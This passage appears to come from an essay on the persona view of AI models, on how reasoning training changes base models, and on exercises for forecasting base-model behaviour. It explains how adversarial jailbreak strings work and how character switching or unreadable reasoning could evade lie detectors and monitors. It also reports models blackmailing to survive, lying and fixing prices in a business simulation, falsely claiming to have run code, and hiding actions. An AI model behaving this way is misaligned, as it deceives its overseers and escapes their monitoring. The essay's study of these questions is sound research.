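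Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limited ability to simulate the Assistant. They suggest that, for the sum, the network predicts both that the Assistant will answer "no" to questions that look like tricks and that it will know arithmetic, and that the output is inconsistent because it reflects both predictions.

Marks and colleagues explain adversarial strings in a similar way. These are sequences of apparent nonsense, found by automatic search, that make a chat model grant harmful requests. No sensible character would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues compare the strings to a drug that affects the author of a story. They also point out that the search looks for strings that make the response begin with something like "Sure". After that opening, the most consistent continuation is one in which the Assistant is willing to help.

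These replies lead to testable predictions. If the predictions failed, the replies would only be excuses, since limited ability could be used to explain away any odd output. If the explanation of adversarial strings is correct, starting the response with "Sure" and leaving out the string should make the model comply about as often as the string does. If the explanation of the sum is correct, Claude should contradict itself less when the sum appears where nobody would suspect a trick, such as in a shopping bill.

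The theory's main method also needs a test in which the forecast comes first. A base model could supply the forecast. Before training a chat model on a new dataset, the researcher writes short descriptions of perhaps ten characters and has the matching base model score the training responses as if each character had written them:

score(h) = average of [log p(y | x, description of h) − log p(y | x, description of an honest expert)]

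The Assistant should come to resemble the characters with the highest scores. The researcher records the ranking, trains the chat model and asks judges who haven't seen the ranking to rate the model's answers on unrelated subjects. With a dozen datasets, the researcher could compare these forecasts with those from a simpler rule, such as that behaviour spreads mainly to similar topics. If the scores predicted no better than the rule, the persona view would have failed as a way to predict assistants, though people could still use it to describe the results. If they predicted much better, the researcher would have successfully used a base model to predict something about a chat model before anyone measured it.

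### Where the agency lies

Even a correct theory of the Assistant could leave out other sources of goal-directed behaviour in the network, and developers who rely on the Assistant's good character for safety would miss them. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* similarly objects that persona theory is an incomplete model of AI behaviour and therefore a risky basis for a plan. Marks and colleagues describe several accounts of what might lie behind the Assistant, and consider the current evidence too weak to choose between them.

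In the most alarming picture, the network is an alien actor with its own aims, and it plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those aims. People often draw it as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network is a neutral engine, like an operating system, and all the aims belong to the characters it runs.

The third picture falls between these and adds a mechanism that selects among characters, which Marks and colleagues call a router. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users engaged, and the network learns to try a different character whenever a user loses interest. The system as a whole then behaves as if it wanted to hold users' attention, even though none of the characters wants to. In the fourth picture, the network writes a story with the Assistant in it. A sincerely helpful Assistant could then turn bad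 because the plot seems to call for it, without being able to foresee the change.

Each picture would gain support from different observations:

| Picture | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Alien actor | The same unusual aim appears under many different characters, and in text without an Assistant, at the expense of what those characters want |
| Neutral engine | Aims change completely with the character, and suppressing a trait of the Assistant inside the network removes the related behaviour everywhere |
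| Selecting mechanism | Every passage fits some ordinary character, but the switches between characters serve a goal that training rewarded |
| Implied author | Changing the genre of a conversation changes what becomes of the Assistant, and events outside any character's control also follow the plot |

Marks and colleagues can explain Claude's preference for certain outcomes of a coin flip with an alien actor, a leaky engine or an author, so the preference doesn't show which explanation is right. Chat models also write notebook files and other ordinary documents outside the chat format. These documents show no sign of a consistent aim, which is some evidence against the alien actor. But an actor that was careful about when to act would leave no sign of its aim there either.

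Marks and colleagues' main argument against an alien actor is that pretraining already gives the network many models of goal-directed people, and adapting one of these should be simpler than building a new agent from nothing. But reinforcement learning can build an agent from nothing, as it did with networks that learned chess and Go without human examples, so the argument weakens as developers use more reinforcement learning.

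The selecting mechanism is the easiest of the four to study because a researcher can build one. Marks and colleagues imagine a network with two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training rewards the network for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to have Alice lie or switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know.

A follow-up question in the same reply should show whether Alice is lying or the network has switched to Bob. If Alice is lying about the Olympics, she will still know who won the 2022 World Cup, and Bob won't. One commenter on the essay proposed training a detector on the network's internals, using cases where the Assistant lies, and checking whether it also responds when the network only switches characters. If it didn't, a developer who relied on lie detectors would miss this kind of deception, since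 none of the characters would be lying.

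## Testing these intuitions on reasoning-trained models

Reasoning-trained models learn to reason at length in writing before they answer. Years earlier, GPT-3's users got a base model to work in steps by prompting alone. The training may therefore mostly teach the model to do routinely what the base model could already do, in which case intuitions from base models should carry over. If it adds abilities or aims that the base model lacked, fewer of those intuitions will carry over.

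### Asking GPT-3 to show its work

In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell explained why working in steps should help. When the answer has to be the first token of the continuation, the network must compute it in a single pass through its layers. A model that writes down intermediate results, as a person might on scratch paper, can use them when it predicts later tokens, so no single pass has to solve the whole problem. They suspected that having to answer in the first token was partly why GPT-3 barely beat random guessing on some sections of MMLU.

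They also warned against letting the model answer too early, because any reasoning that follows an answer only justifies it. An opening such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices" puts the reasoning first.

Their evidence was thin. They cited demonstrations in which a person guided GPT-3 through math problems, but they ran no benchmark. In their own example, the f(f(3)) problem, GPT-3 worked in steps and still got the answer wrong.

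A blog post, *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3*, measured the effect on one question. After four solved examples, GPT-3 had to say whether legal compliance software was a good product to sell to startups. It gave a 42% probability to "No", the answer the blogger wanted. When the blogger added a line of reasoning to each example, GPT-3 first wrote that startups are small and have no legal department, and the probability of "No" rose to 88%.

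But one of the new lines included the point that startups are usually too small for an in-house legal team, so GPT-3 may have reused it. The lines also clarified what the blogger meant by a good product. A researcher could separate the effect of this added information from the benefit of scratch paper by putting each line of reasoning after its label instead of before it. The prompt would then contain the same explanations, but GPT-3 would have to answer without reasoning first.

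Benchmarks soon gave stronger evidence. In 2022, researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" raised an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. The added sentence contains no information about the problems, so it can't have helped by clarifying them. Prompting Google's 540-billion-parameter base model, PaLM, with eight worked examples that included reasoning also produced the best accuracy on GSM8K at the time.

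### What pass@k measures

To find out whether training adds an ability, researchers need to know what the base model could do before, and one attempt per problem is a poor guide. They use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts solves a problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a pass@128 of about 92% on that problem. Someone who tried it once would probably conclude that the model couldn't solve the problem. If training then raised the rate to 90%, the same person would think the model had learned something new.

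In practice, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. This is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain at least one success.

A benchmark score averages pass@k over many problems, and the model that leads with one attempt per problem may not lead with many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 20% of attempts, while its trained version always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt, the trained version leads by 60% to 20%. With five attempts, the base model leads by 67% to 60%, and with 16 its score rises to 97% while the trained version stays at 60%.

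High values of k also reward guessing. On a four-option question, random guesses have a pass@16 of 99%. Programs that must pass a set of tests are much harder to guess, but when answers are short, someone should check the working. The prompt also affects pass@k, since a base model that responds to each question with another question will score low even on problems it could solve.

### Evidence that training draws out existing abilities

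Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that real models show the pattern in the invented example. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) says that the reasoning-trained models did better at small k, but their base models matched or beat them at large k. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, in which training narrows the range of outputs, making a correct answer more likely on the first attempt.

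In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model, got wrong with greedy decoding but right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem.

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

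The base model solved all 29, but a few must have been much harder for it than the rest. If all 29 had been equally hard, a rate of 23.5% per attempt would have given a pass@16 of about 99%.

Du and colleagues also studied how short training changed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. They counted an answer as strictly correct only if it was right and in the format the grader expected. Reinforcement learning raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and use of the format from 9.2% to 53.3%, but accuracy regardless of format changed much less.

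The internal features that grew most were tied to things like arithmetic operators, step breaks and answer delimiters. When Du and colleagues strengthened these features in the untrained model, its strict accuracy rose to 19.2%. Much of the early gain therefore came from the model writing a different kind of document, which a base-model user would try to get with a better prompt.

Both results come from small Qwen2.5 models doing mathematics. According to Lambert, these models' training data probably contained problems very similar to the benchmarks. The results are therefore good evidence about familiar problems but weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

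In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild reasoning-trained models from their base models. They used each reasoning-trained model's network activity to sort the sentences in its reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found a vector that, like a persona vector, pushes the base model towards writing that sort of sentence.

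In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the text. Whenever the reasoning-trained model would have chosen a different next token, the software checks which kind of step that model is taking and adds the matching vector to the base model. The measure of success is

gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning-trained accuracy − base accuracy)

For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on three mathematics tests while steering only around 5% to 12% of tokens. For four distilled models, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, they recovered about 11%. They recovered almost none of the gap for the two smallest distilled models and 15% to 20% for the two largest. For a ninth model, trained by both methods, they recovered about 20%.

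Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps its base model can already perform, whereas distillation, which trains a model on another model's reasoning, adds new ones. If so, experience with base models is a better guide to models trained by reinforcement learning than to distilled models.

But the hybrid relies on the reasoning-trained model throughout to decide when to steer. The base model could carry out a check when steered to, but it might not have started one at the right time without steering. On a hard problem, choosing when to check may be most of the skill. Venhoff and colleagues also trained the steering vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning-trained model's next tokens, so the vectors contain some of what that model learned in training. However, there are too few vectors per model to store solutions.

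### Evidence that training builds new procedures

Nobody can list everything in a real language model's pretraining data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (July 2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe avoided this problem by inventing a small world with 20 symbols and fixed rules for replacing a symbol with a string. If one rule turns b into "dff", a model can expand b to "dff" or contract "dff" to b. They pretrained a small model on random sequences of single steps, then used reinforcement learning to train it to contract long strings to a target symbol.

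The model had 256 tokens for each solution, so a solution written one rule at a time would fit only at the easiest of five levels. Abdulsalam and colleagues gave the pretrained model 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. It solved 10 problems at the first level, 3 at the second, 1 at the third and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems from the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, although its training had included only the first three levels.

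It did so by combining rules. If "ae" contracts to c and "bc" contracts to a, then "bae" can go straight to a in one step, a move that appears nowhere in the pretraining data. The reward depended only on the final symbol and the form of the solution, so the model could also have earned it with invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step and found that the model increasingly used valid steps.

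A second method, which only imitated successful attempts, improved faster at first and then stalled. Successful attempts can contain invalid steps, and imitation copies those too. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures on the same problem, which discourages steps common in the failures.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain the pretrained model's failures. It made 16,384 attempts at each of the two hardest levels without a success, which puts its average success rate there below about 0.02%. At that rate, 16 attempts would solve a problem about 0.3% of the time. A badly framed prompt can't explain them either, because the pretraining text had only one format.

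The token limit is the main caveat. With a higher limit, the pretrained model could have tried the same problems one rule at a time, so reinforcement learning added a shorter procedure, which the limit made necessary.

The same thing happened in a real language model. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, using made-up names for the gates. On circuits too long for this method, the model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 such circuits within 16 attempts, each time using at least one valid shortcut. It also applied a shortcut that no training problem had required, and did so correctly in seven of nine circuits.

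Sun and colleagues found an even larger change on puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game. The player writes a program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, for example accepting every robot whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours. Sun and colleagues invented both the programming language and the puzzles, so the solutions could not have been in any model's training data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, but it solved all of them after reinforcement learning.

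Rewarding only complete solutions had failed because no attempt earned the reward. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding programs for the share of test cases they passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, and then accuracy rose abruptly.

The starting model had already been through instruction tuning, which often narrows a model's outputs. The result shows that reinforcement learning extended what the instruction-tuned model could do, but the base model might have solved some of the puzzles. Running the base model with a few worked examples in the prompt would show whether it could.

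### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments used very different tasks. School mathematics is common in the training data, and a base model that can't reliably solve a problem may still solve it one time in five. The invented grammar and the *Manufactoria* puzzles required procedures that weren't in the data.

The success rate at the start also determines whether reinforcement learning has anything to work with. GRPO, the method in several of these studies, samples a group of G answers to each problem and rewards those that do better than the group's average. If all succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from. The chance that a group contains both is

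1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight answers per group, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 99% if the model succeeds half the time, 15% if it succeeds in 2% of attempts, and 0.08% if it succeeds once in 10,000. A short run on hard problems will therefore mostly improve what the model could already do. A long run may produce enough rare successes for the model to learn from, and partial credit, as in *Manufactoria*, can guide the model before it fully solves a problem.

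*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math models. The models improved most when trained on problems the base model sometimes solved. Training on very hard problems had erratic results and sometimes made the model worse, because a rare success may be a lucky guess. In one case, the model earned the reward for a geometry problem by writing only "40".

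The length of training can decide which side a study supports. In the grammar experiment, early successes mostly used single rules. Shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 iterations and overtook single rules after about 12,500. Researchers who had stopped at 5,000 would have concluded that reinforcement learning only strengthened existing steps. Du and colleagues saw a smaller version of this when they trained for another 2,000 steps. Accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model had become better at solving problems.

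Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a solution needs five unusual steps, and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It gets all five right in 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of attempts, so 128 attempts would yield at least one correct solution only 4% of the time. If training raises each step to 95%, the model solves the problem in 77% of attempts. Training has then made solvable a problem that the base model couldn't solve in practice, although the base model could already produce each step.

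Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the steps need to be in place before reinforcement learning. They compared two versions of the pretraining data in which contractions were about equally common. Reinforcement learning produced the shortcuts after pretraining on the version where contractions followed one another more often, but not after pretraining on the other. Hu and colleagues describe similar work in which reinforcement learning generalised well after the model had learned basic skills separately, but poorly after it had trained on complete solutions. A researcher who wants to predict what training will add should therefore sample the base model for short sequences of useful steps as well as for finished answers.

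Scale remains the largest gap in the evidence. The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most have far fewer. The largest reasoning-trained models get much more reinforcement learning than these did. In both experiments that tracked training length, longer training produced more that was new, so the view that training only draws out existing abilities is probably least accurate for the largest models.

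### Does the character survive?

A model can gain new abilities and keep the same character. In a forum debate, a defender of the persona view pointed out that a model can play a person who knows something no human knows. The pass@k experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether the Assistant still behaves like a character from the training data.

Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025. Marks and colleagues had the impression that the persona view did not become a weaker guide to their assistants' behaviour over that year, but they did not measure this, and they work for a company that deliberately gives its assistant a character.

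Some of their examples do come from reasoning-trained models. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and miscopied a number by hand. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. It isn't obvious why rewarding correct answers would produce either behaviour, but a model drawing on human characters could easily show both.

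Marks and colleagues also say the view might weaken as models learn more in post-training, because they would then have less need to rely on characters from pretraining. They consider the evidence mixed on how much models learn at that stage. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

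The tasks could also become too unlike anything people do. A model that reads industrial sensors or runs hundreds of factories has few human characters to imitate. But the growing amount of web text about assistants gives each new generation of models a character to build on.

In the forum debate, a critic argued that models had already moved away from their pretraining. The critic said that prompting used to be a skill full of odd details, and that the exact wording of a question greatly affected the answer, but that reinforcement learning had mostly ended this. The critic expected personas to have little influence on models capable of taking over the world, and offered to bet on it.

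Others replied that models had come to understand requests more as people do, and took this to mean that training had strengthened the personas. The change in prompting fits both accounts, because post-training removes most of a base model's uncertainty about what kind of document it is in, regardless of how it affects the persona.

Behaviour that looks goal-directed can be just as ambiguous. When Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to maximise profit in a simulated business, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. It may have been playing the familiar character of a ruthless businessperson, or training may have taught it to pursue a target by whatever means work.

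A better test would use checkpoints from a single long run of reinforcement learning. The researcher would first record how each checkpoint's behaviour on other subjects should change if the persona view is right, then give every checkpoint the same small set of examples that suggest a character, such as code with unrequested security holes. If the predictions were accurate for early checkpoints but not for late ones, the critic would be right about the direction. If they were accurate throughout, Marks and colleagues would have evidence for what is now an impression.

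### Is a reasoning trace speech or computation?

A reasoning-trained model's written working, called its reasoning trace, reads like someone thinking aloud. The trace could be the Assistant speaking in character, as it does in the rest of its text, or it could be a calculation that the network uses to produce the Assistant's answer, without any character necessarily speaking.

Marks and colleagues are unsure which description is right, and the answer matters for safety. They would expect a character's thoughts to stay readable, whereas training could turn a mere calculation into a private code, sometimes called neuralese, that leads to correct answers but that no human monitor can follow.

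The 2021 argument for working in steps favours calculation, since written results help later tokens whoever seems to be writing them. The grammar experiment also shows that a reward can change the written steps, because the model began by writing every rule and later combined several in one step. Abdulsalam and colleagues could check the combined steps because they knew all the rules, but a person reading an English trace has no such list. Their token limit made combining rules necessary, so ordinary training may not have the same effect, though developers who penalise long traces would create a similar pressure.

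Some parts of a reasoning trace seem to have little effect on the model's answer or behavior. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which models that reconsidered their reasoning mostly confirmed the answer they already had. In the blackmail scenario, removing the models' statements about survival barely changed how often they blackmailed anyone.

A line such as "f(3) = 9" can be both what a careful student would write and a result the model uses in its next step. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher can change the line to "f(3) = 8" and let the model continue. If the final answer changes from 81 to 64, the model used the written number. If it stays at 81, the model may have corrected the error, which the rest of the trace may show, or it may not have relied on the line at all.

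To test whether a reasoning trace is a character's speech, the researcher could give the model the same problem twice, with the Assistant written as anxious in one prompt and overconfident in the other. If the tone of the trace changes but the order of the steps and the accuracy do not, the tone belongs to the character, and a monitor should not treat it as a sign of how certain the answer is.

### Which intuitions still hold

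| Intuition from base models | Present standing for reasoning-trained models | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes in prompt wording greatly change the result | Probably weaker in ordinary chats, though this rests mainly on users' experience | Give a matched pair five wordings of each of 100 problems and compare how much accuracy varies |
| Document cues determine what kind of text follows | Still useful outside the chat template, as when Claude Opus 4.6 completed a notebook file; weaker inside it | Sample 50 continuations of the same text with and without the template, and count how many continue the document |
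| A persona predicts behaviour in new situations | Still useful in 2025, by Anthropic researchers' own impression; may weaken with more reinforcement learning | Record forecasts in advance and test them on early and late checkpoints from one training run |
| The base model's sampling range shows what training can bring out | Good for familiar mathematics and short training; too narrow for some new tasks with long training or partial credit | Sample the base model 1,024 times per problem with several prompts, then count the problems that only the trained model solves |
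| Reading the text shows how the model reached its answer | Unreliable without an experiment, because some steps affect the answer and others don't | Change an intermediate result and see whether the final answer changes to match |

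## Practising the skill and turning observations into findings

Most intuitions about base models began as impressions formed by people who had read a great many continuations. People with hundreds of hours of practice usually sound sure of these intuitions, but confidence is poor evidence of skill. A better test is for them to write down, before sampling, how often they expect each outcome to occur, and then compare that forecast with the samples.

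### Four exercises

A newcomer needs only a raw interface to a small base model, such as Prelude 9B, set to temperature 1 without truncation. The pass marks below are rules of thumb.

The first task is to get correct answers without writing an instruction or a question. To get the names of capitals, for example, the learner might write an atlas page that gives a country's area and currency and stops after "Capital:". The learner adjusts the page using ten countries, then tests it on fifty others. The page passes if it gets at least 90% as many right answers as a plain few-shot prompt gets on the same fifty. This comparison keeps learners from failing because of facts the model never learned.

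Next, the learner practises recognising what kind of document the model is continuing. A partner takes the first forty words of ten web pages, leaving out the titles. For each opening, the learner reads five of the model's continuations and picks which of four strings would best fit further down the page, such as "Ingredients", "References", "14 comments" or "Share this article". A script measures each string's log-probability after the opening and subtracts its log-probability after a neutral opening, because some strings are common everywhere. The learner passes by picking the script's top-scoring string for at least eight of the ten pages. Guessing would give two or three matches on average, and eight or more less than once in 2,000 attempts.

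The third exercise is to change a model's continuation by changing one cue. Buck (2022), in *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models*, recommends altering a text to find out where a model relies on a shortcut. One of the post's test strings is "Grass is green, egg yolk is". A learner could predict how the probability of "yellow" will change when "green" is replaced with "tall", then measure it. With a longer document, such as a forum thread, the learner changes the date, predicts which way the replies will shift, and compares 100 continuations of each version. The learner passes if the replies shift by at least 20 percentage points in the predicted direction, and by clearly less after an irrelevant change.

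The last exercise, which William_S suggested in a comment on Buck's post, is to predict what percentage of samples will have some property, then draw a large number and rate them. William_S also proposed guessing which tasks in a big benchmark a model could do. Buck thought the benchmark idea was too broad and preferred questions like how much less reliably a model repeats a name from 100 tokens back than from 50. Narrow questions are also better practice, because a learner can settle a dozen in an afternoon. A learner passes by scoring better than both a simple baseline and another person.

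### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure is the Brier score. If p is the forecast, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. When the event occurs in a fraction q of continuations, the average cost is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's own error, which disappears only when p equals q. The second comes from the randomness of sampling, and no forecaster can remove it. If a behaviour occurs in 70% of samples, a forecast of 0.7 gets an average score of 0.21. A forecast of 1 averages 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5.

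Here is a short contest with invented numbers. The baseline always forecasts 30%, the average share in earlier rounds.

| Property of the continuation | Observed share | Learner | Partner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forum reply disagrees with the first post | 40% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| A news item quotes someone | 80% | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| A recipe includes a warning | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
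| Someone in a dialogue leaves the room | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| An answer follows a bare question | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.204 | 0.224 | 0.250 |

A forecaster who knew all five shares exactly would still have scored 0.18. The learner is ahead, but the bad forecast about the forum thread accounts for three quarters of the learner's avoidable error, so two more like it could reverse the result. A contest with fifty prompts would be fairer. The most useful partner is someone who knows chat models well but has never used a base model. If that person does equally well, the practice has not improved the learner's forecasts.

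Calibration alone is too easy a target. *Are language models good at making predictions* points out that always saying 50% about a fair coin achieves it. The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones.

A Brier score (lower is better) also shows when a forecaster ranks cases well but gives bad numbers. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of whether fine-tuning a model on a given dataset would significantly increase a failure such as sycophancy. The chat model GPT-5.6 Sol received four useful signals, including how often each failure had emerged in earlier training runs. It ranked the cases almost as well as a simple statistical model with the same signals. Given one case where the failure emerged and one where it didn't, it gave the first a higher forecast 78.5% of the time, against 80.1% for the statistical model. But its Brier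 score was 0.206, against 0.134. The failure emerged in only about 22% of the test cases, so someone who knew that rate and forecast 22% every time would have scored about 0.17. A learner with the same weakness should move every forecast some way towards the base rate.

Most beginners will probably be overconfident. In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, Carlini (2023) asked website visitors to estimate how likely GPT-4 was to answer each of 28 questions correctly. The game used log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Answering 50% every time would have given a loss of 0.69. On 26 of the 28 questions, the average loss on Carlini's results page was higher than that. The visitors were volunteers and many of the questions were odd, but most visitors would have done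 better by being less certain.

### Taking one hunch from transcript to experiment

Astral Codex Ten reports that GPT-3 would sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence, then break off and generate a comment that this was an example of text from a transformer language model. The post attributes this to GPT-3's training on web pages that quoted and discussed GPT-2's loops. It includes one example and doesn't give a frequency. A reader might suspect that base models treat unexplained repetition as a sign that a machine wrote the text.

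To test the hunch, the researcher first turns it into a sentence that could be false: "If the last sentence of a passage repeats eight times for no apparent reason, continuations will attribute the text to a machine at least three percentage points more often than if that sentence appears once."

Next, the researcher writes the prompts and keeps them fixed from then on. Each of ten different kinds of passage, such as a recipe or a match report, has three versions: one plain, one with the repetition, and one with the repetition under a heading that explains it, such as "Lines written in detention". If the model talks about machines more only when the repetition is unexplained, it is probably using the repetition as evidence about the author. If the increase is the same under the heading, the model may simply have learned that repetition and discussions of language models go together.

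Controls like the detention heading matter because raw rates can mislead. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B only on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. Without such a control, researchers who found a 6% rate after training on harmful data could easily attribute it to the harm in the data.

The coding rule must also be written down before anyone samples. In this example, a continuation counts if it says within 300 tokens that a program, bot or language model produced the repeated words. A footer saying that WordPress generated the page doesn't count, nor does a character complaining about a broken record. Continuations that never leave the loop count as misses, and the write-up gives their number separately. Software strips any repeated sentences from the start of each continuation, since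 raters could tell from them which version they were reading.

Small changes to such a rule can have a large effect on the result. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model outputs with different judge models and different treatment of borderline scores, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A researcher who chooses the rule after seeing the texts can therefore determine the result, perhaps without noticing.

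The researcher then draws new samples, because the transcripts that suggested a hunch can't also be used to test it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, is a good example of this step. Before scoring any test data, its researchers wrote down the direction and expected size of thirteen results and drafted the text they would use if each one failed. Nine of the thirteen held. One that failed was an effect of +0.22 in the development data but −0.01 in the test data.

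Sampling a hundred continuations of each version gives 3,000 texts per model. The analysis should compare versions within each passage, because a large effect that appears only in the recipe would be a finding about that recipe. Rewording the repeated sentence and moving it to the middle of the passage would show whether the effect depends on the sentence's wording or position.

The next step is to test the effect on a second model, and many effects disappear there. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes an instruction meant to increase protective language in conversations between simulated agents. In the pilot, it passed the researchers' check, which required a ratio above 1.2. In the main experiment, which used a GPT model and a Qwen model in Japanese and English, the four ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.17. The researchers reported all four, excluded nothing, and concluded that models respond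 differently to the same instruction.

Pythia would be an interesting second model for testing the repetition hunch, since its training text should contain less discussion of machine-written prose. But its abilities are limited, so a difference between the two models would be hard to interpret. A cleaner test of the explanation is to run the same passages on one model, dated 2009 in one version and 2024 in the other.

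If the repeated sentence makes no difference, the write-up should report the null result next to the original transcript. If it does make a difference, the finding is about behaviour. Gupta and colleagues separate claims about behaviour from claims about mechanism, and the two need different evidence. Counting continuations, however many, would not show that the network contains a detector for machine-written text.

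### What experienced researchers advise

In a 2022 post, Buck, who worked at the AI safety group Redwood Research, recommended spending a lot of time with language models, writing with their help and learning their quirks. He offered to fund people to do this for a few months. He expected them to be useful to interpretability researchers, who need to know which behaviours are worth explaining, and to teams looking for inputs that lead a model to misbehave. One commenter expected the skill to have major limitations and to be useful mainly alongside other techniques.

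Later advice is more about speed. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, a guide by someone who supervises such projects, recommends starting by sending 10 to 100 messages to various models, then trying worked examples, then fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning as a last resort. This is because a single message can sometimes settle a question that would otherwise take a training run. The guide estimates that most people can become good at this kind of research, of which prompting is only one part, with 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice. However, it recommends chat interfaces for the first step and doesn't cover learning on base models.

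*Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* tries to work out how Owain Evans, whose group discovered emergent misalignment, finds research questions. It guesses that one method is to start from a real quirk in a model's behaviour and investigate it until it yields a theory. It also reports that Evans wants a result to be extremely clear, ideally to fit in a sentence or two, and not to depend on comparing tiny effects. The repetition hunch would meet that standard only if the effect turned out to be large.

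*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) argues that prompting reveals abilities nobody knew to look for, while interpretability has mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected. The claim about interpretability no longer holds up well. According to *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, a tool that puts a network's activity into words found signs that Claude Mythos was hiding what it had done, even though the model's written reasoning gave no hint of this. The tool can, however, make things up.

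All this advice rests on personal experience. No study seems to measure whether prompting models, base or otherwise, improves anyone's research. The nearest evidence is discouraging, though it concerns research intuition in general. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 specialists in language processing and showed them pairs of research ideas from their own areas. Five people judged each of 45 pairs, and the majority picked the more successful idea in 48.9% of cases. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could be as high as about 60%, but probably not much higher.

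A lack of feedback may explain this. GPT-4.1 also scored close to chance on a larger set of such pairs, at 51.9%, but reached 77% after Wen and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs. People may not learn the way GPT-4.1 did, but someone who samples a base model can see the outcome of every forecast within minutes.

Casual contact with a model can even do harm. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 judgements from people who saw a model's answer to one question and then estimated how likely it was to answer another correctly. Where mistakes had serious consequences, people were overconfident about the largest models. When people see a capable model answer a hard question correctly, they tend to trust it on easier ones that it may get wrong.

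### The case against, and where the practice pays

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) recounts how a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and how stories like this convinced many scientists in the 1970s that apes could learn language. Then Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. The recordings showed trainers unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Someone who rewrites a prompt until a base model produces something uncanny, then keeps the best branch, is in much the same position as those trainers.

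AI research has an anecdote like the water bird story. People often repeat that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit and deceived them into solving a test meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because GPT-4 couldn't. They are happy for researchers to keep publishing such examples, but want them to report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances.

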